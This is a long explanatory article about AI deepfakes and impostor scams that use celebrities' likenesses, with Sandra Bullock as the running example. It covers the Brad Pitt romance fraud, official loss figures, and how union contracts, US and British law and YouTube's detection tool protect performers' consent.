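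A sexual deepfake shows a real person naked, or in a sexual act that never took place. It can harm her even when viewers know it is fake, because they are still looking at a sexual image of her that she never agreed to. Such images can also be used for blackmail. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists 1,764 extortion complaints involving AI in 2025. The FBI does not say how many of them concerned fabricated sexual images.

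Political fakes show public figures saying or doing things they never said or did. In TechRadar's *I’ve seen AIs of me sitting with Obama talking about insane things*, George Clooney described seeing AI versions of himself with Barack Obama, "talking about insane things that we never did". He accepted that some people would take those clips as a joke, and he did not report that they had fooled anyone. He was more worried about a hypothetical fake video in which Vladimir Putin announces a nuclear strike on the United States. Such a video could frighten many people before anyone corrected it, which would be a more serious harm than the damage to Putin's reputation.

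Other images are meant as jokes. They may fool nobody and cost nobody money, but they are still intrusive because they show people who did not agree to appear.

All these uses normally lack consent, so they differ more in whether they rely on deception and in the injury they cause. Scams and false endorsements only work if someone believes them, so a prominent AI label would ruin most of them, but it would do almost nothing for the woman shown in a sexual deepfake. Bullock asked people to be cautious and aware, which is good advice for a fan who gets a message that appears to come from a film star. It does not help someone who finds a sexual fake of herself online, because she could not have prevented it by being careful.

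### The pictures of Bullock's children

The AI pictures of Bullock with her children, which made the family laugh, are harder to judge. In CNBC's transcript she calls them "the A.I., me and my kids", but Emmons quotes her as saying "the AI meme of me and my kids". If she said "meme", the makers were probably joking and did not expect anyone to mistake the pictures for family photographs, but their intent is unclear from CNBC's wording.

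The people who made the pictures apparently had nobody's permission. Bullock had hidden her children's faces for years. Her son Louis was 16, and outlets gave her daughter Laila's age as 11 or 12. It is less clear what the pictures revealed. Without photographs of the children, an image generator has to make up their faces. Bullock's remark about "what they have chosen" may refer to this, which would explain why the family found the pictures so funny. If the makers had real photographs, the pictures may have shown roughly what she had been trying to hide.

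A picture that shows Bullock beside a child with an invented face can still affect her real daughter. Viewers would take the child to be Bullock's daughter, and the girl's classmates know who that is. They could tease her with the picture even though the face looks nothing like hers and is not, strictly speaking, her likeness.

The family's laughter is good evidence that these particular pictures did them little harm, but it was not consent, because strangers had already made and shared the pictures. Bullock also seems to have been recounting an apology to her children, since she introduces it with "I'm like" in both transcriptions. She had not made the pictures, so she was presumably sorry that her fame had exposed her children to them.

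Bullock continued to protect her children's privacy after the summit. On 10 May, less than four weeks later, she posted an old photograph of herself with both children for Mother's Day, as Us Weekly's *Sandra Bullock Shares Rare Glimpse of 2 Kids While Celebrating Mother's Day* reported. Hello!'s *Sandra Bullock shares extremely rare photo of kids Laila and Louis* noted that the children's faces were partly obscured.

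The pictures strangers made as a joke about Bullock's family could do more harm if someone used them to deceive, though from what Bullock said about the joke itself, "evil" would be too strong a word for it. An impostor could send one to a fan as a private snapshot that only the real Bullock would have. The fake would be harder to check because Bullock has protected her children so well that few genuine photographs exist for comparison. The makers of the "Practical Magic 2" trailers had a similar advantage before Warner Bros. released its own, since viewers had no official trailer to compare them with.

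### Bullock's impersonators

In February 2025 Bullock told People magazine that any account claiming to be her or anyone associated with her was a fake "created for financial gain or to exploit people around me". She said she did not participate in social media and that her family was focused on helping law enforcement. Fox News reported that her statement followed a complaint by her sister, the baking instructor Gesine Bullock-Prado, whom scammers were also impersonating.

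Bullock-Prado described getting "weird & scary emails" at her home and business from men who believed they were in a relationship with Bullock. Some had paid thousands of dollars. The men had met the fake Bullock through one of the impostors posing as Bullock-Prado, then moved to private messages and other sites. An introduction from Bullock's sister might well convince a fan who would doubt a message from Bullock herself.

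The impostors also ran false groups in which a fake Bullock-Prado posted "official statements", according to Good Morning America. The real Bullock-Prado blamed "crime rings" for the accounts and said the ones she had reported were still up. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told Fox News it was removing the accounts.

Neither sister said that the scammers had used AI. A scam like this can work with real photographs, a plausible account and patience. The 2025 warning is therefore evidence that people were exploiting Bullock's fame, but not that they used AI to do it.

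The evidence of AI comes from *Prebunk*, a July 2026 fact check by Tereszcuk for the site Lead Stories, which collected several TikTok accounts that used AI versions of Bullock. The fake Bullock asks for phone numbers and offers to talk over viewers' personal problems. In other clips she shows off a mansion and invites people to visit, or promises the keys to a new truck to anyone who sends an address. One profile calls the account her "only real account".

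Some of these fakes are poor. In one clip Bullock speaks with a British accent, and Tereszcuk writes that the woman in the mansion video is clearly someone else. The same clip often appears on several accounts, so it can stay up after TikTok removes one of them. Tereszcuk concludes that the clips are meant to scam people, which is very likely given what viewers are asked for. She does not identify anyone who lost money to them.

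By then fans had a genuine account to check against. Sources disagree on when Bullock opened it. Tereszcuk says February 2026, but Gomez, writing on 15 April, says it was the day before. The April date is much better supported. Boorstin told the summit audience on 16 April that Bullock had "just joined", and Us Weekly wrote in May that she had joined "last month". Bullock told Boorstin that she had been on social media "quietly, just to learn and shop", so she may have registered the account earlier and left it empty, but fans could first see it on 14 April.

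A fan who gets a message from someone claiming to be Bullock can now check the sender's account name against @sandrabullock, which posts about her work and does not ask followers for personal information. If the names differ, the message is almost certainly from an impostor. Similarly, a video that appears on an account with a string of digits in its name but not on Bullock's own probably did not come from her.

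But opening the account also made impostors harder to spot. Until April, fans could assume that every Sandra Bullock on social media was fake. Now an impostor can claim to be writing from her second, private account. The real account may also help scammers find victims, because according to AARP they look through the comments on a celebrity's posts and write to the fans who left them. Bullock had about 6.5 million followers by the day of the summit. Reese Witherspoon, who has long had a large genuine following, also had to warn people this year about impostors sending private messages in her name on TikTok and Instagram. AARP's helpline has recently had many reports of scammers impersonating both women.

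### The false Brad Pitt

The best-known victim of a celebrity impostor is a 53-year-old French interior designer, identified only as Anne, who believed for more than a year that she was in a relationship with Brad Pitt. She told her story on the French TV programme "Sept à Huit" on 12 January 2025. *Brad Pitt slams ‘awful’ AI scammers who faked relationship* (Nolan, 2025) describes how the fraud worked.

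The scammers reached Anne through fake social media accounts. She was going through a divorce and was not used to social media. Sometimes the victim makes contact first. In AARP's *A Celebrity Friends You and Asks for Money. Don’t Do It*, a 66-year-old woman called Linda wrote to an Instagram account she thought was the actor James Spader's and was surprised when "Spader" replied.

Anne was suspicious at first and thought it was ridiculous. To convince her, the scammers sent forged documents and AI-made pictures, including selfies of Pitt in a hospital bed. A scammer can use a fake video or a cloned voice in the same way. Johnny Depp warned his fans that month that AI could now imitate his face and voice. Simpler evidence can also work. Linda noticed warning signs too, but a picture of Spader in jeans and a golf shirt was enough to reassure her.

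The scammers also wrote to Anne on WhatsApp. Moving to private messages is one of the clearest signs of fraud, because it takes the conversation away from other fans and the site's checks. The messages usually become frequent and affectionate quickly. A scammer posing as Bob Dylan convinced a 69-year-old woman in Louisiana that he was in love with her, although she was not much of a fan.

The impostors then asked for money, explaining why a film star would need it before the victim could object. The false Pitt told Anne that his divorce from Angelina Jolie had frozen his bank accounts and that he had to pay for kidney treatment. Linda's "Spader" told her that his management team controlled his money. The false Pitt's story also made his request urgent.

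After the first payment, Linda's scammer kept asking for more money over the next year, including a $10,000 "loan" for a holiday together. She packed her bags and waited for him to take her to the airport. She lost nearly $100,000 in total. Anne lost her life savings of €830,000, or about $850,000.

Two women in Spain lost €352,000 to a different Brad Pitt impersonator, whom they had met through an online fan page. Spanish police arrested five people. Relatives sometimes recognize what is happening but can't stop it. A Virginia woman told AARP that her family had said from the start that her 71-year-old sister's actor friend was a fraud, but her sister didn't believe them.

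After the broadcast, people on social media mocked Anne for believing the pictures, and the channel TF1 withdrew the programme to protect her. Netflix's French account advertised four films in which viewers could see Brad Pitt "(really) for free". The football club Toulouse made a similar joke and later apologised. This mockery gave other victims who saw it good reason not to tell anyone they had been deceived.

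AI clearly helped the people who defrauded Anne, because they needed pictures of Pitt that no photographer had taken. Whether they would have failed without it is less clear. The impostors who took thousands of dollars from Bullock's admirers a little later may have done so without AI, and Linda's scammer won her trust with one ordinary-looking photograph.

### The official loss figures

In 2025, Americans filed more than a million reports of impostor scams with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, making up nearly one in three of the fraud reports it received. The FTC (2026) put the losses at $3.5 billion, nearly 20% more than the year before and about three times the 2020 figure.

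AARP notes that impostors more often pose as government agencies, banks, relatives or friends than as celebrities. Reports to the FTC of people impersonating government officials rose 40%, partly because of text messages about unpaid road tolls. The FTC does not publish a separate total for celebrity impersonation or for scams that use AI.

The FTC's summary gives 2025 losses from romance scams as "$1.48 million", up 22%, but "million" must be a misprint for "billion". Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion*, which uses FTC data, shows that losses had passed $1.16 billion by the end of September.

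The summary puts this at $2,020 per person, far less than Anne lost, but that figure is evidently a median. In the third quarter of 2025, the median loss was $2,218, while about 11,200 people lost a total of $398 million, an average of roughly $35,500 each. The average is 16 times the median because a small number of people lose very large sums. Anne's case is extreme, but losses on that scale account for much of the money.

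The FBI's total is lower. The bureau recorded 23,159 complaints about romance and similar confidence scams in 2025, with losses of $929 million. People aged 60 and over filed fewer than half of those complaints but suffered 63% of the losses. Victims can report the same fraud to both agencies, so adding the two totals would count some cases twice.

Unlike the FTC, the FBI counts AI-enabled scams separately, starting with its 2025 figures (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026). It recorded 22,364 such complaints and $893 million in losses, but romance and confidence scams accounted for only 626 of the complaints and $19 million of the losses. That $19 million was about 2% of all losses to romance and confidence scams. The average loss was about $30,000 in the AI cases, compared with $40,000 for the category as a whole.

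Investment fraud accounted for $632 million, or 71%, of the AI-related losses. The FBI says that fake investment clubs attract victims with AI-made videos and voices of celebrities, chief executives and other trusted figures. Fake celebrity endorsements may therefore cost victims more than fake celebrity romances. But the FBI does not separate cases involving a fake celebrity from those where scammers only used AI to write their messages, so its figures do not show how much the public lost to fake celebrities.

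The AI count depends on victims noticing AI and mentioning it, and some probably do not notice. The FBI points out that investment scams of all kinds cost more than $8 billion, and takes the gap as a sign that many victims do not realise AI was involved. The gap alone does not show this, because many of those scams may not have used AI.

Both agencies also miss most fraud. The FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026) cites a 2021 study which found that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private consumer organisation. Total losses can't be estimated by multiplying the official figure by 20, because people who lose their savings may be more likely to complain than people who lose $40, or less likely after seeing what happened to Anne.

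### Recognising a fake

The FBI considers AI-made material increasingly difficult to detect, but some of it still has noticeable faults. Tereszcuk advises people to look for garbled lettering, objects that merge, clothes that change between shots and flat, unnatural speech. She also suggests checking for an AI label and running the first frame through a reverse image search, which may lead to the original. Looking for faults will probably become less useful as video models improve. An image search does not depend on the quality of the fake, but it cannot find an original for a newly generated clip.

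Tereszcuk ran the truck video through Hive Moderation, a detection tool, which rated it 99.9% likely to be AI-generated. The score is the software's own estimate for a single clip, so it supports her conclusion about that video but does not mean that the tool is right 999 times out of 1,000. Measuring the tool's accuracy would require testing it on a large set of real and fake videos, including fakes from models its makers had not seen, and counting both the fakes it missed and the real videos it wrongly flagged.

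Even a very accurate detector can mislead people when fakes are rare. Suppose one catches 99% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real videos. If 100 out of 10,000 videos are fake, it will flag 99 fakes and 99 real videos, so half of its warnings will be wrong. On the TikTok accounts that Tereszcuk examined, nearly every clip of Bullock is probably fake, so a warning would almost always be right, but viewers who already know this about the accounts would have little need for the detector.

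People's judgement depends heavily on the circumstances. Those who laughed at the pictures of Pitt in hospital had already heard that they were fake, while Anne saw them during a long and affectionate correspondence with someone she wanted to believe. Both she and Linda had doubts at the start, so both could imagine a fraud. Asking people to sort real clips from fake ones would show how well they can spot faults in a video, but it would reveal little about how they would react to a message from someone they had come to love.

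The safest test is therefore what the supposed celebrity asks for. Pitt's publicist, Matthew Hiltzik, told AARP that fans should assume any text or direct message from a celebrity is false. The FBI advises people never to send money, gift cards or cryptocurrency to anyone they know only online or by phone. Fans can follow both rules without knowing anything about AI, and the rules work as well against a perfect video as against a stolen photograph. They don't help against sexual deepfakes or a faked announcement of war, which can do harm even when nobody is asked for anything. For protection from those, people have to rely on the law and on the platforms that carry the images.

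## How contracts, laws and platforms protect consent

Bullock's appeal for people to be "incredibly cautious" is too vague for a court to enforce. To protect an actor, a contract or law has to require people to ask before using her face, let her complain if they don't, and ensure that the complaint leads to payment or removal. How much of this protection an actor gets depends largely on who made the picture.

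Suppose a fan posts a YouTube trailer with a realistic AI-generated Bullock. A scammer posts a TikTok video in which a fake Bullock offers viewers the keys to a truck, as real accounts have done. A studio that has hired her for a film makes a digital replica of her and wants to use it in scenes she did not shoot. Of the three, only the studio has an agreement with her union.

### What actors won in 2023

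Fran Drescher, who led SAG-AFTRA during the 2023 strike, called informed consent and pay for AI copies of actors a "deal breaker", according to Fortune (2023). The contract that resulted from the strike still governs most of what happens when a studio wants a replica.

SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) explains the rules to members. An "employment-based" replica is one that a studio makes in connection with a film the actor is working on, often by scanning her. The studio must tell her about a scan at least 48 hours ahead, or when it hires her if that is later. It must also describe in reasonably specific terms what the replica will do, and get her consent.

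If a studio scanned Bullock for a film, it would own the replica, as it owns the footage. But it would need her consent again to use the replica in another film, including a sequel, or in a way she had not agreed to, and in most cases it would have to pay her again.

An "independently created" replica is made outside any such job. An actor might own one and license it to a studio for a film on which she does no other work. The 2023 terms required her consent for this too, but left the price to negotiation.

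SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI*, written for members deciding how to vote, acknowledges the main weakness, which is that a producer can refuse to hire an actor who won't agree to a replica. The union adds that producers were already making scans a condition of employment, though less openly, and that actors would now at least know beforehand. Actors would also have to sign the consent separately, so a studio could not hide it in the small print.

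A star like Bullock could probably refuse to be scanned and keep the part, but a background actor who refuses may lose the job to someone else. The contract does forbid studios to use replicas to avoid hiring background actors. If a studio would have needed an actor for a week, it can't scan him on the first day and use his replica for the rest.

Some members thought this was not enough. The actors Justine Bateman and Matthew Modine gave AI as a reason to vote against the deal. It passed with 78.33% of the vote on a turnout of 38.15%, according to SAG-AFTRA.

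### The 2026 agreement on replicas

SAG-AFTRA's members approved a new contract on 4 June 2026, which runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. The *Summer 2026* (2026) issue of the union's magazine reports that 91.42% of votes were in favour, and TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* gives the turnout as 19.25%. About 18% of eligible members therefore voted yes, compared with about 30% in 2023. Dalton (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA approves a four-year contract with studios and streamers*, describes the talks as free of drama and the result as widely expected, which gave people little reason to vote, so the drop need not mean that members liked the new deal less.

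The new terms on replicas mostly close gaps in the old ones. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) reproduces the union's account of them. The most important change may be the one covering replicas made without a scan. Software can now build a replica from footage a crew has already filmed, so a studio might have argued that rules written around scanning did not apply. The new contract makes clear that such a replica is still employment-based, with all the same protections.

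The new contract also narrows when a studio may use a replica to alter a performance without further consent. The result must still stay within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded", but a script now counts only if the actor received it by the last day she performed the scene. The old wording did not specify which script, so if a writer added a speech six months after filming, a studio could have claimed that the speech was scripted and had the replica deliver it.

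The 2023 contract also let studios use a replica to dub an actor into another language without her consent. The new contract requires her consent, but only for films that begin shooting on or after 1 July 2027. Actors who license an independently created replica now get at least a performer's day rate, plus residuals (the payments actors receive when a film is shown again or moves to another market).

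Studios can no longer use a replica of an actor during a strike if the use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work. The union had conceded in its 2024 bulletin that a studio could keep using a replica during a strike if the actor had agreed beforehand. That rule would have weakened the next strike, since studios could have collected consents in advance.

Studios must also limit access to replicas and protect them from copying. A studio that sells a replica generally remains responsible for how the buyer treats it, unless the union approves the buyer and the buyer accepts the same duties in writing. The contract forbids studios from using a minor's replica to show the child nude or in a simulated sex scene, even if they make the child look older.

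A studio now needs an "articulable business reason" before it asks to scan an actor, but it does not have to volunteer the reason, so the actor has to know that she can ask for it.

### Synthetic performers

Synthetic performers raise a different problem, because there is no actor whose consent a studio could seek. The 2023 contract instead required studios to notify the union and bargain. Before the 2026 talks, the union wanted a stronger measure. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the union was considering a "Tilly tax", named after Tilly Norwood, which would make a synthetic performer cost a studio as much as a real one.

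The agents' summary lists no such fee. Studios accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and say they do not intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They must show that value over both a live actor and a digital replica. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that this narrows the exception considerably, because a replica can do nearly everything a synthetic performer can, and the actor it is based on must consent and be paid.

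His argument is sound but incomplete. TheWrap noted that neither side defined "significant additional value", and much will depend on whether an arbitrator counts money saved. A studio could argue that a cheaper character leaves more to spend on the rest of the film. If the union wins in arbitration, damages could exceed what a human actor would have earned. That could discourage studios much as a tax would, though a tax would apply every time, not only when the union wins.

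Critics within the union warned that studios would face little constraint, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*. They also objected to the contract's length. It lasts four years instead of the usual three, and the union cannot call a strike over synthetic performers until it ends in 2030. RedShark News (2026) raised the same concern, noting how fast AI is changing. The studios had asked for the extra year, and the union says it agreed only after they offered members enough in return.

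The critics have a strong point about time. ChatGPT was less than four years old when members voted, and few negotiators in the spring of 2022 would have thought to ask for a clause on synthetic actors. The union keeps the right to bargain and to go to arbitration before 2030, but it will have to rely on untested wording, without the strike threat that won the 2023 terms.

### Consent to training

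All these rules concern the output of AI systems, but there is also a dispute about the material used to train them. A company could train a video model on thousands of films, including Bullock's, and the model might learn from her how people look when they are trying not to laugh. It could then generate an invented person who laughs a little like her. No viewer would recognise Bullock, so the result would not be her replica, even though her work had helped to make it.

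Consent to the use of an actor's face is the actor's to give, but a studio normally owns the copyright in a film and so decides whether it can be copied. Bullock would therefore usually have no say in the copying of films she acted in, unless a contract expressly gave her a share in that decision.

The "Stealing Isn't Innovation" campaign is mainly about AI training. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative-industry groups, launched it in January 2026 to protest against AI companies that take creative work without permission and to ask them to license it instead. The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses* (2026) describes what appears to be the campaign's letter and lists Vince Gilligan, the creator of "Pluribus", and Sean Astin, SAG-AFTRA's president, among its signatories.

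Astin's union has won little control over AI training in film and television. It did not get a ban on training in 2023. It explained that courts were still deciding whether training requires consent, and it kept the right to argue that it does. Under the 2026 contract, a studio that sells a licence to train AI on actors' performances must notify the union and, if asked, discuss the deal, including pay, "if any", for the actors.

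Even this duty applies only when an unaffiliated company pays the studio for the licence and the public can buy or use the AI system. A studio that trained a private model on its own films would apparently not have to tell the union. For that reason, the duty might not cover Netflix, which bought Ben Affleck's company and its tools for training AI on a production's daily footage.

The union won stronger protection in its 2025 contract for advertisements, which SAG-AFTRA says forbids companies to train AI on performers' data without their consent. The difference may be partly because film studios give up more by agreeing to ask, since they can make money by licensing a century of archived performances.

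An AI company could resolve the campaign's main complaint against it by licensing Warner Bros.' whole library, since it would then have permission and would have paid, but the actors in the films might still get nothing. Licensing protects actors only if their contracts say what share they receive, and the 2026 contract only gives the union a meeting at which it can ask for a share.

### The right of publicity and its limits

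Neither the fan nor the scammer has signed a contract with SAG-AFTRA, so Bullock would have to rely on the law against them. In the United States her main protection is the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name and likeness. It comes mostly from state law and varies by state.

At its simplest, the right of publicity stops a shop from printing an actor's face on a mug without her permission, or a company from falsely claiming that she recommends its shampoo. Newspapers can still print her photograph with a story about her, and comedians can still impersonate her. The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, also allows filmmakers to portray real people without asking, because requiring permission would let politicians block unflattering biographies.

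The 2023 actors' contract includes similar exceptions for independently created replicas, covering comment, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody, docudrama, and historical or biographical work. The union stresses that these exceptions do not apply to a replica that an actor helped make on a job.

California courts decide the difficult cases by asking whether a work transforms the celebrity's likeness or merely reproduces it. The state's supreme court set out this test in *Comedy III v. Saderup* (2001), where an artist had sold T-shirts with his realistic drawing of the Three Stooges. He lost because the drawing's value came mainly from their fame. In *No Doubt v. Activision* (2011), a California appeals court applied the test to a video game with lifelike copies of the rock band. The game's makers also lost, because the copies performed songs, as the band was famous for doing.

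An AI fan trailer is rather like that game, because it shows a lifelike Bullock doing what she is famous for, acting in a film. The fan could argue that the trailer is a tribute with a new story and that he sold nothing. An exaggerated trailer in which the Owens sisters run for Congress would have a better defence as parody. A court might also be more lenient with a hobbyist than with a channel that earns advertising money from her face. Bullock might well win against a commercial channel, but the outcome is uncertain enough that few actors would think a single trailer worth the legal fees.

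The scam video is a much easier legal case. A scammer who uses Bullock's face to get phone numbers has no serious free-speech defence, and if he takes money he also commits fraud. Her problem is finding him, since he may be abroad under a false name, and his account will be gone by the time a court hears the case.

She might then want to sue the site that carried the video. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, shields websites from most claims over what their users post. It has an exception for intellectual property, but US appeals courts disagree about whether that exception includes the right of publicity. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), the Third Circuit allowed a Philadelphia newsreader to sue over a dating advertisement that used her photograph. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, limits the exception to federal rights, which excludes the right of publicity because it comes from state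 law. An actor's chance of holding a site responsible can therefore depend on where she sues.

### New laws in California and New York

California's AB 2602, in force since January 2025, covers contract clauses that allow a digital replica to do work an actor would otherwise have done in person. Such a clause is unenforceable if it does not describe the intended uses in reasonably specific terms and the actor had neither a lawyer nor a union negotiating for her. New York has a similar law.

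These laws take the idea of a "reasonably specific" description from the actors' contract and apply it to people the contract does not cover. They would do little for Bullock, who has a union and could afford a lawyer, but they matter more to a student who signs a release for a non-union film.

A companion California law, AB 1836, protects performers after death. SAG-AFTRA had told members in 2023 that such protection was "very limited", especially in creative works like films. AB 1836 now requires anyone who puts a digital replica of a dead performer in a film or sound recording to get permission from whoever controls the rights, usually the family, with exceptions for uses such as parody and documentary. The makers of "As Deep as the Grave" had the support of Val Kilmer's family, so a law of this kind would not have stopped them.

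New York also requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers, under a law that took effect in June 2026, as Tech Jack Solutions noted. The law would not apply to a fake Bullock, because that would be a replica of a real performer. Where it does apply, it requires disclosure but not consent.

### The federal bills

Supporters of the NO FAKES Act want to replace some of this patchwork with a single national right. The bill was the federal measure that SAG-AFTRA backed in the spring of 2026, and in March Crabtree-Ireland called on Congress to pass it. By mid-June, an open letter from the union supporting the bill had 16,000 signatures (Fuster, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*).

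The bill would give everyone, famous or not, a federal right to control digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. People and companies would be liable for making or distributing an unauthorised replica (Donaldson, 2026). Online platforms would have to remove replicas that the person shown had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

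The bill describes this as a federal intellectual property right, so it would probably also settle the disagreement over Section 230. Bullock could then hold TikTok to a duty to act, in California as well as in Pennsylvania, without first finding the scammer. This is the bill's greatest advantage over existing law and the reason platforms and free-speech groups have examined it so closely.

Before the committee vote, Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) reported that platforms could be liable for up to $750,000 per work and would have to monitor for replicas as well as respond to complaints. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes the bill. Writing for the group in *Tell Congress*, Trendacosta (2026) argues that the bill would add a layer of internet censorship and fail to target the real harms to privacy.

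That objection is a strong one. A moderator with only a few minutes can't easily tell whether a trailer is parody. If leaving it up could cost the company $750,000 and taking it down costs almost nothing, the company will take down many lawful parodies. A narrower law could confine the heaviest penalties to scams and sexual images, where removal would suppress little of value. But it would leave actors with weak protection against convincing replicas in other people's films, which are one of the things SAG-AFTRA most wants to prevent.

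The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the NO FAKES Act on 18 June 2026. The bill has sponsors from both parties, as IPWatchdog's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026) notes, and Marsha Blackburn, one of its two lead sponsors, said that AI should not give scammers a "free pass". Even so, Cogent Strategies reports that Republican senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised concerns about free speech, and that Democrat Alex Padilla drew attention to the duties the bill places on platforms.

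The vote was still progress, since three earlier versions of the bill had stalled before that stage. But Congress had not passed it by 21 November, when the talent agent Bryan Lourd was still urging lawmakers to do so (Galindo, 2026, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*). Lourd runs Creative Artists Agency, which earns its money from performers' work and so has an interest in their control over it. The House of Representatives has its own version, which its judiciary committee had not taken up by June, according to Tech Jack Solutions. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

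Congress has already passed a much narrower law, the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The law makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove these images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Federal Trade Commission enforces that duty.

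This helps people who find a sexual deepfake of themselves online. It would not help Bullock with a fan trailer, a truck scam or an ordinary studio replica, because none of these is an intimate image. Congress found it easier to agree on intimate images, probably because hardly anyone defends them, whereas the head of the studio that made the film is among those who defend a fan trailer.

### The gap in British law

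British law contains no general right to one's own image. An actor who objects to an AI replica of herself has to rely on law developed for other purposes, such as privacy, data protection, libel or "passing off", which stops traders from misleading customers about who is behind a product.

The singer Rihanna won a passing-off case against Topshop in 2015 over a T-shirt that carried her photograph. She won because customers were likely to think she had approved the shirt, not because the shop had used her face without asking. By the same reasoning, Bullock would have a good claim in Britain against a scammer who invented her endorsement, if the scammer could be found. Her claim against a fan whose trailer carried a clear label would be poor, because removing the deception may also remove most of her case.

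In an open letter of 30 November 2026, Equity asks the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, to close this gap. It calls for "personality rights" over a person's voice, mannerisms, movements and likeness, which performers, politicians and the public could all use. Euronews' *Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett among actors urging UK government* (2026) reports that Judi Dench signed the letter. Equity gives sexualised videos of women and deepfakes of politicians as examples of the harm.

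The letter's proposal is broader than the NO FAKES Act because it includes mannerisms and movements, which are hard to define. A law that protected mannerisms without an exception for comedy could put impressionists out of work. The letter is more cautious than the American bill in another way, since it concentrates on "malicious" replicas. A fan who made a "Practical Magic 2" trailer out of affection would not be malicious, so if the government adopted the word literally, a harmless motive could become a defence to using someone's face without asking.

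The letter also accuses AI companies of "industrial-scale theft" of artistic works for training. Personality rights would not stop that, because a company can train a model on an actor's films without producing her likeness. Equity is also pursuing protections through contracts, and The A.V. Club reported that the union's film and television members were voting on new terms with British producers that include protections against digital scanning. Such terms could matter to American productions too, since British tax incentives helped pay for "Practical Magic 2".

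### YouTube's likeness detection

Even a strong legal right is slow to enforce, but a platform can remove a video within hours. YouTube now has a likeness-detection tool that helps people find fakes of themselves. It offered the tool to members of its Partner Program in late 2025, then to politicians, officials and journalists in March 2026. The tool is now open to everyone aged 18 or over, according to *Made on YouTube 2026* (Stout, 2026).

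A person has to enrol before using YouTube's tool. At launch, this meant agreeing to let YouTube process her face, then supplying a photo ID and a short video of herself. The ID is meant to stop an impostor from enrolling as Bullock and having her real videos removed. Some performers may dislike giving YouTube a record of their face, even for this protection.

YouTube's software then compares the enrolled face with faces in uploaded videos. It looks for videos in which AI seems to have altered or generated the face. A face match alone does not show that a video is fake, so the results can include genuine clips. A star with dozens of films and decades of interviews could get a long list of results.

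The person, or someone working for her, reviews the matches and decides how to respond to each. Bullock could leave a harmless trailer alone and object to one that shows her doing something she would never do. The tool is more flexible than a general ban because it lets her treat fans and swindlers differently.

If Bullock objects to a video, she files a removal request through YouTube's ordinary privacy complaints process. In deciding whether to remove the video, YouTube considers whether it is realistic, whether it carries an AI label, and whether it is parody or satire. Its guidelines are stricter about fakes that show a public figure endorsing a product or committing a crime. A well-labelled fan trailer could therefore stay up despite her request, even though she never agreed to appear in it.

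This still gives actors help finding fakes. While Screen Culture and KH Studio were thriving, studios could claim the money from those channels' videos, but actors had to search for fakes themselves.

YouTube's tool so far matches only faces, so it would miss a cloned voice in a video that doesn't show the person's face, although YouTube plans to add speaking voices later in 2026. It works only for people who have enrolled, and Bullock is not known to have done so. Her children cannot use it themselves because they are both under 18. It might not help them anyway, because it cannot match an invented face to a real child.

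It also works only on YouTube, so it would miss the fake Bullocks on TikTok and anything a scammer sends in a private message.

The table shows what each protection covers if Bullock has not agreed to the use. The NO FAKES Act is not yet law, so the table describes the bill as it stood after the committee vote.

| Protection | AI fan trailer | Scam video | Studio replica | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
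| SAG-AFTRA contract | No | No | Yes | The studio must ask first; the union can go to arbitration if it doesn't |
| US right of publicity | Perhaps, unless a court treats the trailer as protected expression | Yes, if she can find the scammer | Yes, with exceptions for some expressive uses | Bullock must sue |
| California and New York contract laws | No | No | Only if the actor had no union or lawyer, so hardly ever for Bullock | The actor must challenge the clause |
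| NO FAKES Act (not yet law) | Probably, with room for dispute over parody | Yes | Yes | Congress must pass it; then Bullock can complain and platforms must remove |
| Take It Down Act | Only if intimate | Only if intimate | Only if intimate | The person shown must ask; the platform has 48 hours |
| British passing-off law | Only if it misleads viewers about her approval | Yes, if she can find the scammer | Only if it misleads viewers about her approval | Bullock must sue |
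| YouTube likeness detection | Yes, but YouTube may leave the trailer up | Only on YouTube, not on TikTok | Only if it appears on YouTube | Bullock must enrol, review and ask; YouTube decides |
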